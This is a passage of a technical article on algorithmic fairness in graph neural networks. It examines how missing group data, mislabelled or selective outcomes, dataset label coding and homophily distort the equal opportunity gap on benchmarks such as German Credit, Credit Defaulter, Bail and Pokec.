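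Step 5 of the procedure requires knowing which group each positive test node belongs to. Many organisations don't have this information, or have it only for people who chose to disclose it.

Leaving out people with an unknown group is safe only if, among good borrowers in the same group, those who withhold the information are approved as often as those who disclose it. It also shrinks the sample, which raises the standard error. In German Credit, the standard error would rise from 6.6 to 8.5 points if half of the smaller group's positives had no recorded group. *Fairness Theatre* instead reports people of unknown gender as a separate category. This keeps them in the results, but the category has only 42 people in the test set, and any difference from the other categories is hard to interpret.

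The alternative is to infer the group, for example from names or addresses. Suppose an auditor of the loan example assigns 10% of each group to the wrong one, and these mistakes have nothing to do with who gets a loan. The inferred first group then contains 360 good borrowers who belong there and 30 who don't, and its true-positive rate is 84.9% instead of 86%. The inferred second group has 270 and 40, and a rate of 73.8% instead of 72%. The measured gap is 11 points, although the true gap is 14. In general,

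$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times (c_0 + c_1 - 1),$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the shares of good borrowers in each inferred group who really belong to it. Random mistakes thus make a model look fairer than it is.

Mistakes in group labels that are related to the model's predictions can have the opposite effect. If the 30 good borrowers wrongly moved out of the second group all had loans, the measured gap would be 16 points. This could realistically happen on graphs because an auditor might infer a person's group from the same neighbours the model uses to predict repayment. The inferred group and the prediction can then both be wrong for the same people.

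An auditor can also avoid assigning people to one group and use probabilities. If $\pi_i$ is the estimated probability that person $i$ belongs to a group, the group's weighted true-positive rate is

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, Y_i=1,\, \hat{Y}_i=1} \pi_i}{\sum_{i:\, Y_i=1} \pi_i}.$$

*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that this estimate is also biased, and that observed data alone can't limit the bias. If the group probabilities are assumed to be at least as accurate for approved good borrowers as for good borrowers in general, the bias in a large sample is at most (1 + the weighted rate) × the relative error in the estimated number of good borrowers in the group. If the weighted rate is 80% and the estimated number is 5% too low, the estimated true-positive rate could be off by up to 9 percentage points. That is larger than many gaps reported in papers on graph fairness, although the actual bias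 may be much smaller than the bound.

Methods that train without group data still need it to measure the gap directly. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes*, designed their method for cases where privacy law or practical obstacles keep the sensitive attribute out of training. To evaluate it, they assume that the attribute can be requested for the test phase. A bank that could never obtain the attribute could still train such a model, but it couldn't directly check whether the gap had shrunk.

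## What the labels, groups and edges in the test datasets mean

The equal opportunity gap has its intended meaning only if label 1 stands for an advantageous outcome and the data record that outcome correctly. Several standard graph datasets fail one of these conditions, and papers give conflicting descriptions of some labels.

### Deserving people with the wrong label

In the earlier example with two groups of 100 applicants, the model accepts 80% of the recorded good borrowers in each group. In group 1, it accepts 16 of the 20 recorded good borrowers and 8 of the 80 recorded defaulters. But 30 of those 80 might in fact have been qualified, if the lender recorded disputed payments as defaults. If the model accepts these 30 at the same 10% rate as the other recorded defaulters, 3 of them get a loan. Group 1 then has 50 good borrowers, of whom the model accepts 19. The true acceptance rate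 for good borrowers is 38% in group 1 and 80% in group 2, but the measured gap is still zero.

In general, if a share $m$ of a group's good borrowers have the wrong label and the model accepts a share $a$ of them,

$$\text{true TPR} = (1-m) \times \text{measured TPR} + m \times a.$$

Here $m$ is 60% and $a$ is 10%, so the true rate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%. The measured rate is correct only if the model accepts mislabelled good borrowers as often as correctly labelled ones. This is unlikely if the model was trained on the same labels, because it will have learned to refuse people like these 30 borrowers.

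The exact value of $a$ has a limited effect. The model accepts only 8 recorded defaulters in group 1, so the true rate lies between 32%, if none of the 8 was mislabelled, and 48%, if all of them were. The gap is at least 32 points in every case. Defaulters wrongly recorded as good borrowers also distort the result. If 5 of group 1's 20 recorded good borrowers really defaulted and all other labels were right, the true rate could be anywhere from 73% to 100%.

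No calculation on the dataset can reveal these label errors, because the confusion matrices look the same with or without them. An auditor has to check the labels against other evidence, for instance by re-examining a random sample of recorded defaulters. Heidari and colleagues object that even perfectly accurate records can reflect past injustice.

### Outcomes nobody observed

The label is often missing. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it releases them. Statisticians call labels like these *selective labels* because an earlier decision determined whose outcome became known.

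Suppose a loan officer used to decide on applications from the same two groups, and accepted most good borrowers in group 0 but only half of those in group 1. A new model is trained on the officer's records, and its predictions mostly match the officer's decisions.

| Good borrowers | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 20 |
| Officer accepted | 45 | 10 |
| Officer accepted, and so does the model | 36 (80% of 45) | 8 (80% of 10) |
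| Officer refused, but the model accepts | 1 (20% of 5) | 2 (20% of 10) |
| True-positive rate among people with known outcomes | 80% | 80% |
| True-positive rate among all good borrowers | 74% | 50% |

The measured gap is zero, but the true gap is 24 points. The model treats the groups alike once we account for the officer's decision. The test misses the officer's discrimination because it leaves out the people affected. Recording everyone the officer refused as a defaulter wouldn't help, because they would then have label 0 and the gap excludes people with that label.

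A lender could get the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, which costs money. It could also use credit-bureau records, as Hardt and colleagues did. The graph datasets contain neither kind of correction.

### Where the datasets come from

Two papers supplied the six datasets that researchers use most. Dai and Wang (2020) assembled Pokec-z, Pokec-n and NBA in *Say No to the Discrimination*, the paper that introduced FairGNN. The two Pokec datasets are drawn from anonymized 2012 data on the Slovak social network Pokec and cover users from different provinces. NBA combines players' statistics from the 2016–17 basketball season with their connections on Twitter.

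In *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) turned three existing tables into graphs. German Credit comes from a public repository of machine-learning data. Credit Defaulter comes from a 2009 study by Yeh and Lien that compared ways to predict credit-card default. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the third, called Bail or Recidivism, to a study of race and sentencing in US state courts.

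*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later added two networks of researchers from AMiner, a database of academic publications. AMiner-S is the database's largest connected component, and AMiner-L is a bigger sample collected by a random walk along the links.

| Dataset | People | Sensitive attribute | Label | Meaning of 1 | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
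| German Credit | 1,000 bank clients | Gender | Credit risk | Good risk | Similar features |
| Credit Defaulter | 30,000 cardholders | Age (under 25 or older) | Default on the next payment | No default | Similar features |
| Bail (Recidivism) | 18,876 released defendants | Race | Crime after release | Most likely reoffending | Similar features |
| Pokec-z | 67,797 users | Region, sometimes gender | Field of work | No advantaged value | Real ties |
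| Pokec-n | 66,569 users | Region, sometimes gender | Field of work | No advantaged value | Real ties |
| NBA | 403 players | US or overseas | Salary | Above the median | Real ties |
| AMiner-S | 39,424 researchers | Continent | Research field | No advantaged value | Co-authorship |
| AMiner-L | 129,726 researchers | Continent | Research field | No advantaged value | Co-authorship |

### The two credit datasets

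German Credit is the simplest case. The documentation of AIF360, a software library for measuring fairness, uses "good" as the positive label for the same 1,000 clients. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* reports that 700 people in the graph version have label 1, including 499 of the 690 men and 201 of the 310 women. The equal opportunity gap therefore has its intended meaning, comparing how often the model recognizes men and women who are good credit risks. Graph papers compare men and women, but AIF360's own example compares older and younger clients, so a gap reported on "German Credit" in other papers may compare age groups instead.

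Credit Defaulter is more confusing, because its coding changed between the source table and the graph. In the source data, 1 means default, according to the documentation of Lale, another machine-learning library. The copy distributed by imodels also names the target "default.payment.next.month". But in the graph version, 23,364 of the 30,000 cardholders (78%) have label 1. That would be an implausibly high default rate, so 1 must mean *no* default. Agarwal and colleagues started from a version of the table already processed by other researchers, which may be where the labels were reversed.

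Most papers describe the task as predicting default and don't mention the reversal. *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), for example, lists the label as "Future default". The gap compares how often the model correctly identifies younger and older people who will pay, which is what equal opportunity is supposed to measure. A reader of these papers would naturally think it compares how often the model catches defaulters in each age group.

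The mistake can reverse a paper's conclusion about what a model does. *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies fair models with very high false-positive rates. It says that one model, with a rate near 100% on Credit Defaulter, "classifies nearly all customers as credit card defaulters". With the correct coding, the model predicts that nearly everybody will pay, so a bank that followed it would lend to almost every defaulter. Later in the same introduction, the paper warns that high false-positive rates make customers with poor credit look reliable, which fits the correct coding. Its general worry about false positives is therefore justified, but the harm on this dataset is the opposite of the one it describes.

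The labels in Credit Defaulter are selective because everyone in the dataset already had a card. The data contain nobody the issuer turned down, so a small equal opportunity gap can't show that the model would treat young people fairly if they applied for their first card.

### Is Bail about a decision or a crime?

Papers differ on whether the Bail label refers to bail or to reoffending. *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing* (2024) describes the task as classifying whether defendants "are on bail or not", and *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) describes it in nearly the same way. Dong and colleagues ask whether a defendant "deserves bail". Zhu and colleagues instead predict whether a defendant will commit a crime after release, and *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) cites the dataset as an example of recidivism prediction.

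Agarwal and colleagues give both versions. In their main text, they call the two classes "bail" and "no bail", but explain them as defendants who are unlikely or likely, respectively, to commit a violent crime if released. In their appendix, they describe the target as any crime, violent or nonviolent, after release on bail.

The label must record what happened after the defendants were released, not the court's decision. According to the dataset's description, all 18,876 defendants had been released, so "on bail or not" would have the same value for every one of them.

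Label 1 most likely means that the defendant reoffended, though the class sizes don't prove it. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* reports 7,104 defendants (38%) with label 1. If 1 meant "bail", in the sense of no crime after release, 62% of the people whom judges chose to release would have reoffended. A reoffending rate of 38% is already high for people on bail, but it is much more plausible.

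If so, Bail is coded like COMPAS, with 0 as the advantageous prediction. The usual formula then compares how often the model flags reoffenders of each race, when it should compare how the model treats people who did not reoffend. For example, a model might flag 70% of reoffenders in both groups, but 20% of non-reoffenders in one group and 10% in the other. Papers would report an equal opportunity gap of zero, even though non-reoffenders in the first group are twice as likely to be flagged.

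With this coding, the formula can still measure unfairness, but to victims rather than defendants. Failing to flag reoffenders in one group leaves their future victims with less protection, which is unfair if victims mostly belong to the same group as offenders. To measure whether defendants get an equal chance of release, a study should swap the labels before computing the gap, or report the gap in false-positive rates.

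Both kinds of label problem also affect this dataset. Nobody knows what the defendants whom judges kept in jail would have done, and courts can only record offences they learn of. If the police watch one group more closely, they will catch more of its offenders, while more offenders in the other group will keep the label 0. The model's apparent success at flagging reoffenders in each group then depends partly on how closely the police watched that group.

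### A high salary is an advantage, but is it a qualification?

In the NBA dataset, a label of 1 means that a player earns more than the median salary, which is clearly an advantageous outcome. The equal opportunity gap compares how often the model correctly labels well-paid American players and well-paid overseas players.

Salary shows what clubs chose to pay, so the label in NBA records the reward itself. In the loan example, the label records whether a person deserves a loan, and the prediction decides whether they get one. If clubs pay overseas players less for the same performance, some good overseas players will have label 0, and the gap will leave them out because it covers only players with label 1. A model that reproduces the underpayment exactly would make no errors and have a gap of zero.

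The dataset is also small. Dai and Wang use about half of the players, roughly 200, for testing. About 100 of these would earn more than the median, and only about 27 of those 100 would be from overseas if both groups were equally likely to earn that much. Changing the prediction for one of those 27 players would then change the gap by almost four percentage points.

### Labels without an advantaged value

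Pokec's label is a user's field of work, with the several fields in the original data merged into two classes by researchers. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* criticizes this merging because it oversimplifies the data and may distort the comparison between models. A more basic problem for equal opportunity is that working in one field is not better than working in another. The two classes are nearly equal in size. Ye and colleagues report 54% positives in Pokec-z and 51% in Pokec-n.

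The choice of which class to label 1 is therefore arbitrary, but it changes the equal opportunity gap. Suppose a model correctly classifies 70% of the users with label 1 in one region and 65% in the other. For users with label 0, the rates are 60% and 72%. The gap is 5 points because equal opportunity compares only the rates for label 1. If the researcher had swapped the labels, the same predictions would have a gap of 12 points.

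On Pokec, the equal opportunity gap measures whether the model is equally good at recognizing one class of workers in both regions. This could matter if a website used the predictions to show job advertisements, because a worker whom the model failed to recognize would miss relevant offers. Workers in either class could miss offers, so it would make more sense to report the gap for each class, which amounts to checking equalized odds.

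The groups also vary. Dai and Wang compare users by region, as do most later papers, including Pérez-Peralta and colleagues. *Fair Attribute Completion on Graph with Missing Attributes* (2023) allows either region or gender as the sensitive attribute. *FairSample* (2024) runs separate experiments for each and names the four resulting versions of Pokec separately. This is good practice because a model can treat two regions equally and still do worse for women than for men. Gaps from two papers on "Pokec-z" are comparable only if both used the same attribute.

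In the AMiner graphs, the sensitive attribute is the continent of a researcher's institution. The label is the researcher's main field, which the model predicts from their co-authors and the abstracts of their papers. Dong and colleagues restrict the benchmark to two groups and two classes, so some continents share a group and some fields share a class. The gap then shows whether the model recognizes researchers in one set of fields equally well in both sets of continents. This would matter if a conference used the model to find speakers. But good results for one continent can hide bad results for another in the same group.

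*Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* offers two newer graphs, both built from Twitter accounts that follow each other. Sport contains 3,508 athletes, and the task is to predict whether they play basketball or baseball, with race as the sensitive attribute. Neither sport is the better outcome. In the dataset, 92% of the white athletes play baseball, compared with 7% of the Black athletes. Baseball has label 1, so the true positive rate for Black athletes depends only on the Black baseball players, of whom there are 118 in the whole dataset and fewer in a test set.

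Occupation has 6,951 users who work in psychology or computer science, with gender as the sensitive attribute and computer science as label 1. About 49% of the men and 16% of the women are computer scientists. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between how often the model correctly classifies male and female computer scientists. A recruiter who used such a model to search for programmers would overlook the women it misclassified as psychologists. This gives the gap a more natural interpretation here than in the other datasets that predict a field, even though computer science isn't inherently better than psychology.

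### What the edges record

An edge in Pokec means that two people are connected on a social network, and an edge in AMiner means that they wrote a paper together. In German Credit, Credit Defaulter and Bail, the linked people have probably never met. Agarwal and colleagues created the edges by calculating how similar each pair of people is:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{distance between their features}}$$

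They then linked each person to everyone whose similarity to that person was at least a fixed share of the closest match's similarity: 80% in German Credit, 70% in Credit Defaulter and 60% in Bail. For example, if a German Credit client's closest match is at a distance of 0.25, their similarity is 0.80. The cutoff is 80% of that, or 0.64, so the client gets an edge to everybody within a distance of about 0.56.

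The edges in these three datasets connect people with similar records, so a gap measured on them can't show whether it is fair to judge people by their acquaintances. All ordinary credit scoring counts the defaults of people with similar records against an applicant, whereas a model using a real social network could lead to someone being refused a loan because their friends defaulted. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* adds that similarity edges mostly repeat what the features already contain, and *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* gives this as the reason an MLP does well on two of the datasets.

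The edges influence which people's features the network averages together. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* lists the share of edges between each combination of group and label. Adding up the relevant shares gives each graph's homophily, which the table compares with the value expected if edges formed at random.

| Graph | Edges within a group | Expected at random | Edges between people with the same label | Expected at random |
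|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 80% | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| Credit Defaulter | 96% | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Bail | 52% | 50% | 78% | 53% |

Edges in German Credit mostly link people of the same gender, but they barely help distinguish good credit risks from bad ones. A network that averages over these neighbours therefore learns about a client's gender and hardly anything about their credit. Bail's edges carry a lot of information about reoffending but very little about race, even though Agarwal and colleagues included demographic features in the similarity measure. Zhu and colleagues describe all their graphs, including Bail, as having high group homophily, but only 52% of Bail's edges link people of the same race, which is barely more than chance.

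Group homophily is strongest in Pokec, the real social network. According to Dai and Wang's counts, about 95% of links in Pokec-z and 96% in Pokec-n connect users in the same region, compared with 54% and 59% expected at random. In NBA, 73% of links connect two Americans or two overseas players, compared with 61% expected at random.

Papers that use a dataset of the same name may not use the same graph. Some differences come only from how edges are counted. Ye and colleagues report 2,873,716 edges for Credit Defaulter, exactly twice the 1,436,858 that Agarwal and colleagues give, because they count each edge in both directions. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* reports 15,000 fewer edges than Agarwal and colleagues. That is half the number of nodes, which suggests that the higher figure includes edges from people to themselves.

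Other differences are too large for this explanation. Dong and colleagues use a version of Credit Defaulter with 200,526 edges, and *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing* uses one with 152,377, about a tenth of the original number. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues save computing time by using samples of Pokec-z and Pokec-n with 7,659 and 6,185 people. The number of features per user in Pokec-z also varies, from 59 in Dai and Wang's description to 277 in Ye and colleagues'. A model trained on a tenth of the edges averages over different neighbours, so its gap can differ from a published one even if the code, labels and groups are identical.

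## How information from neighbours changes true-positive rates

A graph neural network can give two groups different true-positive rates even if each person's own features are equally informative in both. This happens when the groups have different base rates and people mostly link to members of their own group. A small model can show the effect.

### Four neighbours per person

Suppose each loan applicant has a single feature, a credit record, which equals their label (1 if they would repay, 0 if they would default) plus noise. The noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 in both groups. In group 0, 50% of people would repay, compared with 20% in group 1. The bank lends to everyone with a score above 0.5.

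If the score is the person's own record, the bank refuses a good borrower only when the noise is below −0.5, which is one standard deviation below its mean. The true-positive rate is therefore Φ(1) ≈ 84%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This rate is the same in both groups, so the equal opportunity gap is zero.

Now link each person to four others, chosen at random from the same group. The new score is half the person's own record plus half the average of the neighbours' records. For a good borrower with K neighbours who would repay,

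$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{K}{4} + \text{noise}.$$

The noise in this score has a variance of 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25/4 = 0.078, so its standard deviation is 0.28. The borrower gets a loan if the noise is above −K/8, which happens with probability Φ(0.447K).

| Neighbours who would repay (K) | Good borrower's chance of a loan | Share of group 0 with this K | Share of group 1 with this K |
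|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 41% |
| 1 | 67% | 25% | 41% |
| 2 | 81% | 38% | 15% |
| 3 | 91% | 25% | 3% |
| 4 | 96% | 6% | 0.2% |

Weighting each chance by the share of people with that K gives a true-positive rate of 79% in group 0 and 63% in group 1. The gap is now 16 percentage points, although good borrowers in the two groups have equally good records.

This does not show up in overall accuracy for each group. Accuracy falls from 84% to 79% in group 0 but rises slightly in group 1, to 85%, because most people in group 1 would default and the bank now refuses more of them.

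Even a well-chosen score can produce a gap. Neighbours in this model reveal nothing about a person except their group's base rate. A bank that knew each applicant's group and wanted to minimise errors would use a threshold of 0.5 for group 0 and 0.85 for group 1, giving true-positive rates of 84% and 62%. Averaging over neighbours noisily approximates these group-specific thresholds, even if the bank has deleted the sensitive attribute.

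A graph convolutional network (GCN) relies on neighbours even more heavily. If everybody has four neighbours, one GCN layer gives a person's own record a weight of one fifth. With the threshold still at 0.5, the true-positive rates would be 63% and 30%. Training could move the threshold, but a single GCN layer can't learn a separate weight for a person's own features.

### Homophily, cross-group edges and degree

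The table changes one assumption at a time, using the original half-and-half score and two groups of equal size.

| Assumption about neighbours | True-positive rate, group 0 | True-positive rate, group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, random within the group | 79% | 63% | 16 |
| Four, 60% picked for having the person's label | 91% | 87% | 4 |
| Four, all with the person's label | 96% | 96% | 0 |
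| Four, 30% from the other group | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| Four, 50% from the other group | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| One, random within the group | 71% | 58% | 13 |
| Twenty, random within the group | 83% | 65% | 18 |

Label homophily raises the true-positive rates of both groups. It also narrows the gap between them, because neighbours then provide information about the person and not only about the group. This assumes that label homophily is equally strong in both groups. If good borrowers in one group are more likely to have neighbours who share their label, that difference can itself create a gap.

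Cross-group edges narrow the gap in true-positive rates by making the two groups' neighbourhoods more alike. With random mixing the gap disappears, but the true-positive rate in both groups is 72%, compared with 84% without any edges. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (2022) proves an upper bound on the difference between the groups' representations that depends on group homophily, and argues that cross-group edges smooth out this difference.

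More neighbours make the gap wider when links are random within groups, because a larger average is a more precise estimate of the group's base rate. *FMP* (2022) combines this effect with that of cross-group edges. Averaging pulls the groups' mean features together, which hides group membership, but it also removes noise within each group, which reveals it. The paper proves that the features reveal the group more clearly after message passing if

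$$(\text{share of the distance between group means that remains})^2 \times (\text{connection degree}) > 1,$$

where the connection degree is roughly the number of people averaged, taken from the less connected group. With equal groups and a plain average over four people, this means that message passing makes group membership clearer unless at least a quarter of the links cross between groups.

Zhu and colleagues found a matching pattern when they increased smoothing over the graph in their own model. The demographic parity gap fell on Bail, where links barely depend on race, and rose on German Credit, where most links join people of the same gender.

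Homophily also varies from person to person. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* considers a network trained on data in which everyone with label 0 belongs to group 0 and everyone with label 1 belongs to group 1, so that it learns to treat the group as a clue. The paper then compares two new people who both have label 0 but belong to different groups. Each has $d$ neighbours, of whom a share $h_t$ have the same label as they do. The expected difference between their scores is proportional to

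$$\frac{1 + d(2h_t - 1)}{1 + d(2h - 1)},$$

where $h$ is the label homophily of the whole graph. With $d = 10$ and $h = 0.8$, this factor is 1 for people with typical neighbourhoods and 1.6 for people whose neighbours all share their label. It falls to 0.14 if half of the neighbours do, and to −0.71 if only a fifth do, which means that the advantage switches to the other group. The paper interprets this as a result about demographic parity, but it compares people with the same label, which is closer to equalized odds.

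In the credit-record model, the features contain no information about the group beyond what the label provides. Real features often contain such information, and averaging over neighbours can amplify it. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) tested this on synthetic graphs with equal-sized groups and equally common labels, so any unfairness had to come from aggregation. When most links stayed within groups, networks designed for homophilous graphs amplified information about the sensitive attribute even when the features indicated it only weakly.

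### How segregated are the real graphs?

As the last section showed, about 96% of edges in Credit Defaulter and Pokec-n, and 95% in Pokec-z, join members of the same group. Ye and colleagues report that Pokec-n users have an average of 16.53 links, of which only 0.73 are to the other region. In the four-neighbour model, the gap would shrink only from 16 to 15 points if 4% of links joined different groups.

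These averages mostly describe the larger group. In Credit Defaulter, one age group has 27,315 people and the other 2,685. According to the edge counts in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, only about 2% of the larger group's links lead to the smaller one, but about 42% of the smaller group's links lead to the larger one. That is far below the 91% expected at random, but young cardholders' neighbourhoods are still much more mixed than the 96% figure suggests, so the model with equal groups overstates how isolated this minority is.

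### The comparison with an MLP

The simplest way to test how edges affect fairness is to compare a graph neural network with an MLP, which ignores edges. Xiaowei Qian and colleagues made this comparison in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (2024), using the six most common datasets and averaging five runs of each model.

| Dataset | Accuracy, MLP | Accuracy, GCN | ΔEO, MLP | ΔEO, GCN |
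|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 71.4% | 71.5% | 3.3 | 28.8 |
| Credit Defaulter | 76.9% | 73.6% | 1.8 | 9.6 |
| Bail | 88.1% | 84.5% | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2% | 69.4% | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4% | 70.2% | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| NBA | 67.3% | 72.0% | 0.8 | 3.3 |

One way to read these results is that edges can add a gap. The GCN had a larger gap on five of the six datasets, and on German Credit the difference is far too large to be sampling error. The one exception is Bail, the only graph in which links are almost unrelated to the sensitive attribute. (Label 1 in Bail probably means reoffending, so its gap describes how well the models flag reoffenders.)

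The edge counts suggest how this happens on German Credit. Good risks make up 71% of the neighbours of good-risk men, 67% of the neighbours of bad-risk men, and 64% of the neighbours of good-risk women. A network that relied mainly on neighbours would therefore rank the average bad-risk man above the average good-risk woman. In Bail, 64–70% of a reoffender's neighbours reoffended, compared with 15–20% for everyone else, so the neighbours are useful for both races.

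Qian and colleagues instead see the results as support for their objection that similarity edges add little to the features. The GCN was no more accurate than the MLP on German Credit and less accurate on Credit Defaulter and Bail, so there is little reason to use a graph network on these three datasets. Both readings can be true, since uninformative edges can still reveal a person's group.

Qian and colleagues extend the criticism to all six datasets, but it fits the three real networks less well. On those networks, the GCN was 3 to 5 points more accurate than the MLP. Its gap was also about 3 points larger on both versions of Pokec, so a user would have to choose between higher accuracy and a smaller gap.

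The MLP's advantage on the two credit datasets is also partly misleading. Based on a calculation from the average accuracy, F1 and base rate, the MLPs approved roughly 95% of good risks but also more than 80% of bad ones. The GCNs approved just over 80% of good risks and slightly more than half of the bad ones. A model that approves almost everybody can't have a large equal opportunity gap, so the difference between the models' gaps on these datasets doesn't come only from the edges. The rule for choosing when to stop training can also change such results considerably.

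### Datasets with adjustable bias

Qian and colleagues built seven replacement datasets whose edges are supposed to improve predictions and also carry bias. Two of them are fully synthetic, with 5,000 people each:

1. Each person gets a group and a label, with a chosen probability for each of the four combinations.
2. Each person gets two sets of random features, one centred on a value that depends on the label and the other on a value that depends on the group.
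3. Each pair of people gets an edge with a probability that depends on both people's groups and labels. There are ten kinds of pair, each with its own probability.

A researcher can thus make edges more informative for one group than for the other. Qian and colleagues expect accuracy on nodes that share a group and label to rise when those nodes link to each other more often.

Three more are edited versions of the similarity graphs, with selected edges added or removed. The last two are the Sport and Occupation networks from the previous section.

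| Dataset | Accuracy, MLP | Accuracy, GCN | ΔEO, MLP | ΔEO, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 78.8% | 87.0% | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Syn-2 | 71.0% | 79.0% | 7.6 | 24.1 |
| New German | 71.4% | 82.1% | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| New Bail | 88.1% | 92.2% | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| New Credit | 76.9% | 82.6% | 1.8 | 24.3 |
| Sport | 66.9% | 95.2% | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Occupation | 78.6% | 81.7% | 13.1 | 16.0 |

The GCN was more accurate on all seven, so the edges are now useful. Syn-2 closely resembles the four-neighbour model. Its edge probabilities imply that a person with label 1 has about 69% positive neighbours if they are in group 0, but only 52% if they are in group 1. The true-positive rate in group 0 rose from 73% with the MLP to 89% with the GCN, while in group 1 it fell from 66% to 64%.

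In Syn-1, the MLP's true-positive rate was higher in group 0 (81%, compared with 76% in group 1), but the GCN's was higher in group 1 (92%, compared with 82% in group 0). The absolute gap does not show this reversal. In both groups, about two thirds of a positive person's neighbours are positive, but positive people have about 15 neighbours in group 1 and 11 in group 0. Having more neighbours is an advantage when they are informative, so this difference may explain part of the change.

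The edited credit graphs show that it matters whose edges become more informative. In New German, Qian and colleagues removed 4,000 edges between good-risk and bad-risk men and added 2,500 edges between people with the same gender and label, 2,000 of them between women. The GCN's accuracy was more than 10 points higher than on the original graph, and its gap fell from 28.8 to 6.2.

In New Credit they only removed edges, about 300,000 by their edge counts, all between payers and defaulters in the larger age group. After this, 98% of the neighbours of payers in that group were also payers, compared with 77% in the smaller group. Accuracy rose here too, but the gap grew from 9.6 to 24.3 points.

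On Sport, where about 95% of edges join players of the same sport, using the edges reduced the gap by more than half. On Occupation, which has equally strong label homophily, the gap grew by 3 points, so strong label homophily across the whole graph doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

In experiments by Qian and colleagues, using the graph increased the demographic parity gap on all seven datasets. The equal opportunity gap fell on Sport and barely changed on New Bail, so their conclusion that the graph reduced fairness on every dataset does not hold for equal opportunity.

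### Group means and within-group spread

Most theory about bias from message passing also concerns demographic parity. Kariotakis and Konar give a detailed account of this kind as the basis for their method, FairProp. They look at each person's final representation $h_v$, just before the output layer turns it into probabilities, and trace the disparity to two sources. One is the distance $\delta$ between the groups' average representations, and the other is the covariance $C_k$ of the representations within each group $k$. For two groups and two classes, they prove that

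$$|\bar p_0 - \bar p_1| \le \frac{L}{\sqrt 2}\left(\|W\|\,\delta + 2\max_k \sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(W C_k W^\top)}\right).$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is the average predicted probability of the positive class in group $k$, $W$ contains the output layer's weights, and $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The square root measures how widely the output scores vary within a group. The constant $L = 1/2$ limits how quickly the softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, can change.

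The proof goes from the average prediction in group 0 to the prediction at that group's average representation, then to the prediction at group 1's average representation, and then to the average prediction in group 1. The middle step can change the prediction by at most $L\|W\|\delta$. The other two steps depend on the spread of representations within each group, because the average of a curved function differs from the function's value at the average.

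Two groups with the same average score can still have different average predicted probabilities. Suppose everyone in one group has a score of 1, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 73%. In the other group, half have a score of 5 and half have −3. Their average score is also 1, but their average probability is 52%.

An earlier bound, from a method called FairGAT, has a spread term that grows with the square root of the number of people in the graph. The new bound has no such term, and Kariotakis and Konar prove that it is at least as tight as FairGAT's whenever there are at least as many people as classes.

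FairProp modifies APPNP. APPNP computes an output for each person with an MLP, then repeatedly averages the outputs along the edges, mixing in some of the original output each time. After every round, FairProp shifts the outputs of everyone in a group by the same amount so that all groups have the same mean. An optional penalty reduces the spread within groups. In link prediction, a penalty strong enough to remove the disparity also ruined the predictions.

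For node classification, shifting only the means reduced the demographic parity gap with little loss of accuracy. On Pokec-n, the gap fell from 6.6 to 0.2 points, and accuracy fell from 67.7% to 67.3%. On Bail, the gap fell from 18.4 to 3.5 points, and accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.8%.

The bound covers only demographic parity, and Kariotakis and Konar leave equal opportunity for future work. In the four-neighbour model with equal groups, FairProp's shift would lower every score in group 0 by 0.15 and raise those in group 1 by the same amount. At the same threshold, the demographic parity gap would fall from 30 points to 4. But the true-positive rate would fall from 79% to 63% in group 0 and rise from 63% to 80% in group 1. The equal opportunity gap would go from 16 points in favour of group 0 to 17 points in favour of group 1, because the shift also compensates group 1 for having fewer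 good borrowers.

The bound also can't show whether message passing makes predictions less fair. In the same model, averaging over neighbours leaves the distance between group means unchanged but reduces the spread, so the bound falls by about a third with the same output weights. Yet the actual demographic parity gap at the threshold rises from 20 to 30 points, and the equal opportunity gap rises from 0 to 16.

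Ye and colleagues state a bound on the equal opportunity gap that uses structural entropy, a measure of how evenly a graph's links are spread within and across groups, to limit how much the representations reveal about group membership. They derive the bound for demographic parity and say that equal opportunity follows "identically by conditioning on the label". The earlier example, with equal selection rates and an 80-point equal opportunity gap, shows that this step doesn't hold in general. For the original Credit Defaulter graph, the bound is also more than 100 percentage points, which is larger than any possible gap.

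Kariotakis and Konar's proof is easier to adapt because its three steps work for any two sets of people. Calculating the means and covariances only for people with a positive label therefore gives a valid bound on the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities among those people. Turning this into a method is harder because FairProp needs only each person's group to equalize the means, but equalizing them among positive people would also require everyone's label, which the network is supposed to predict.

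## Why a small measured gap can mislead

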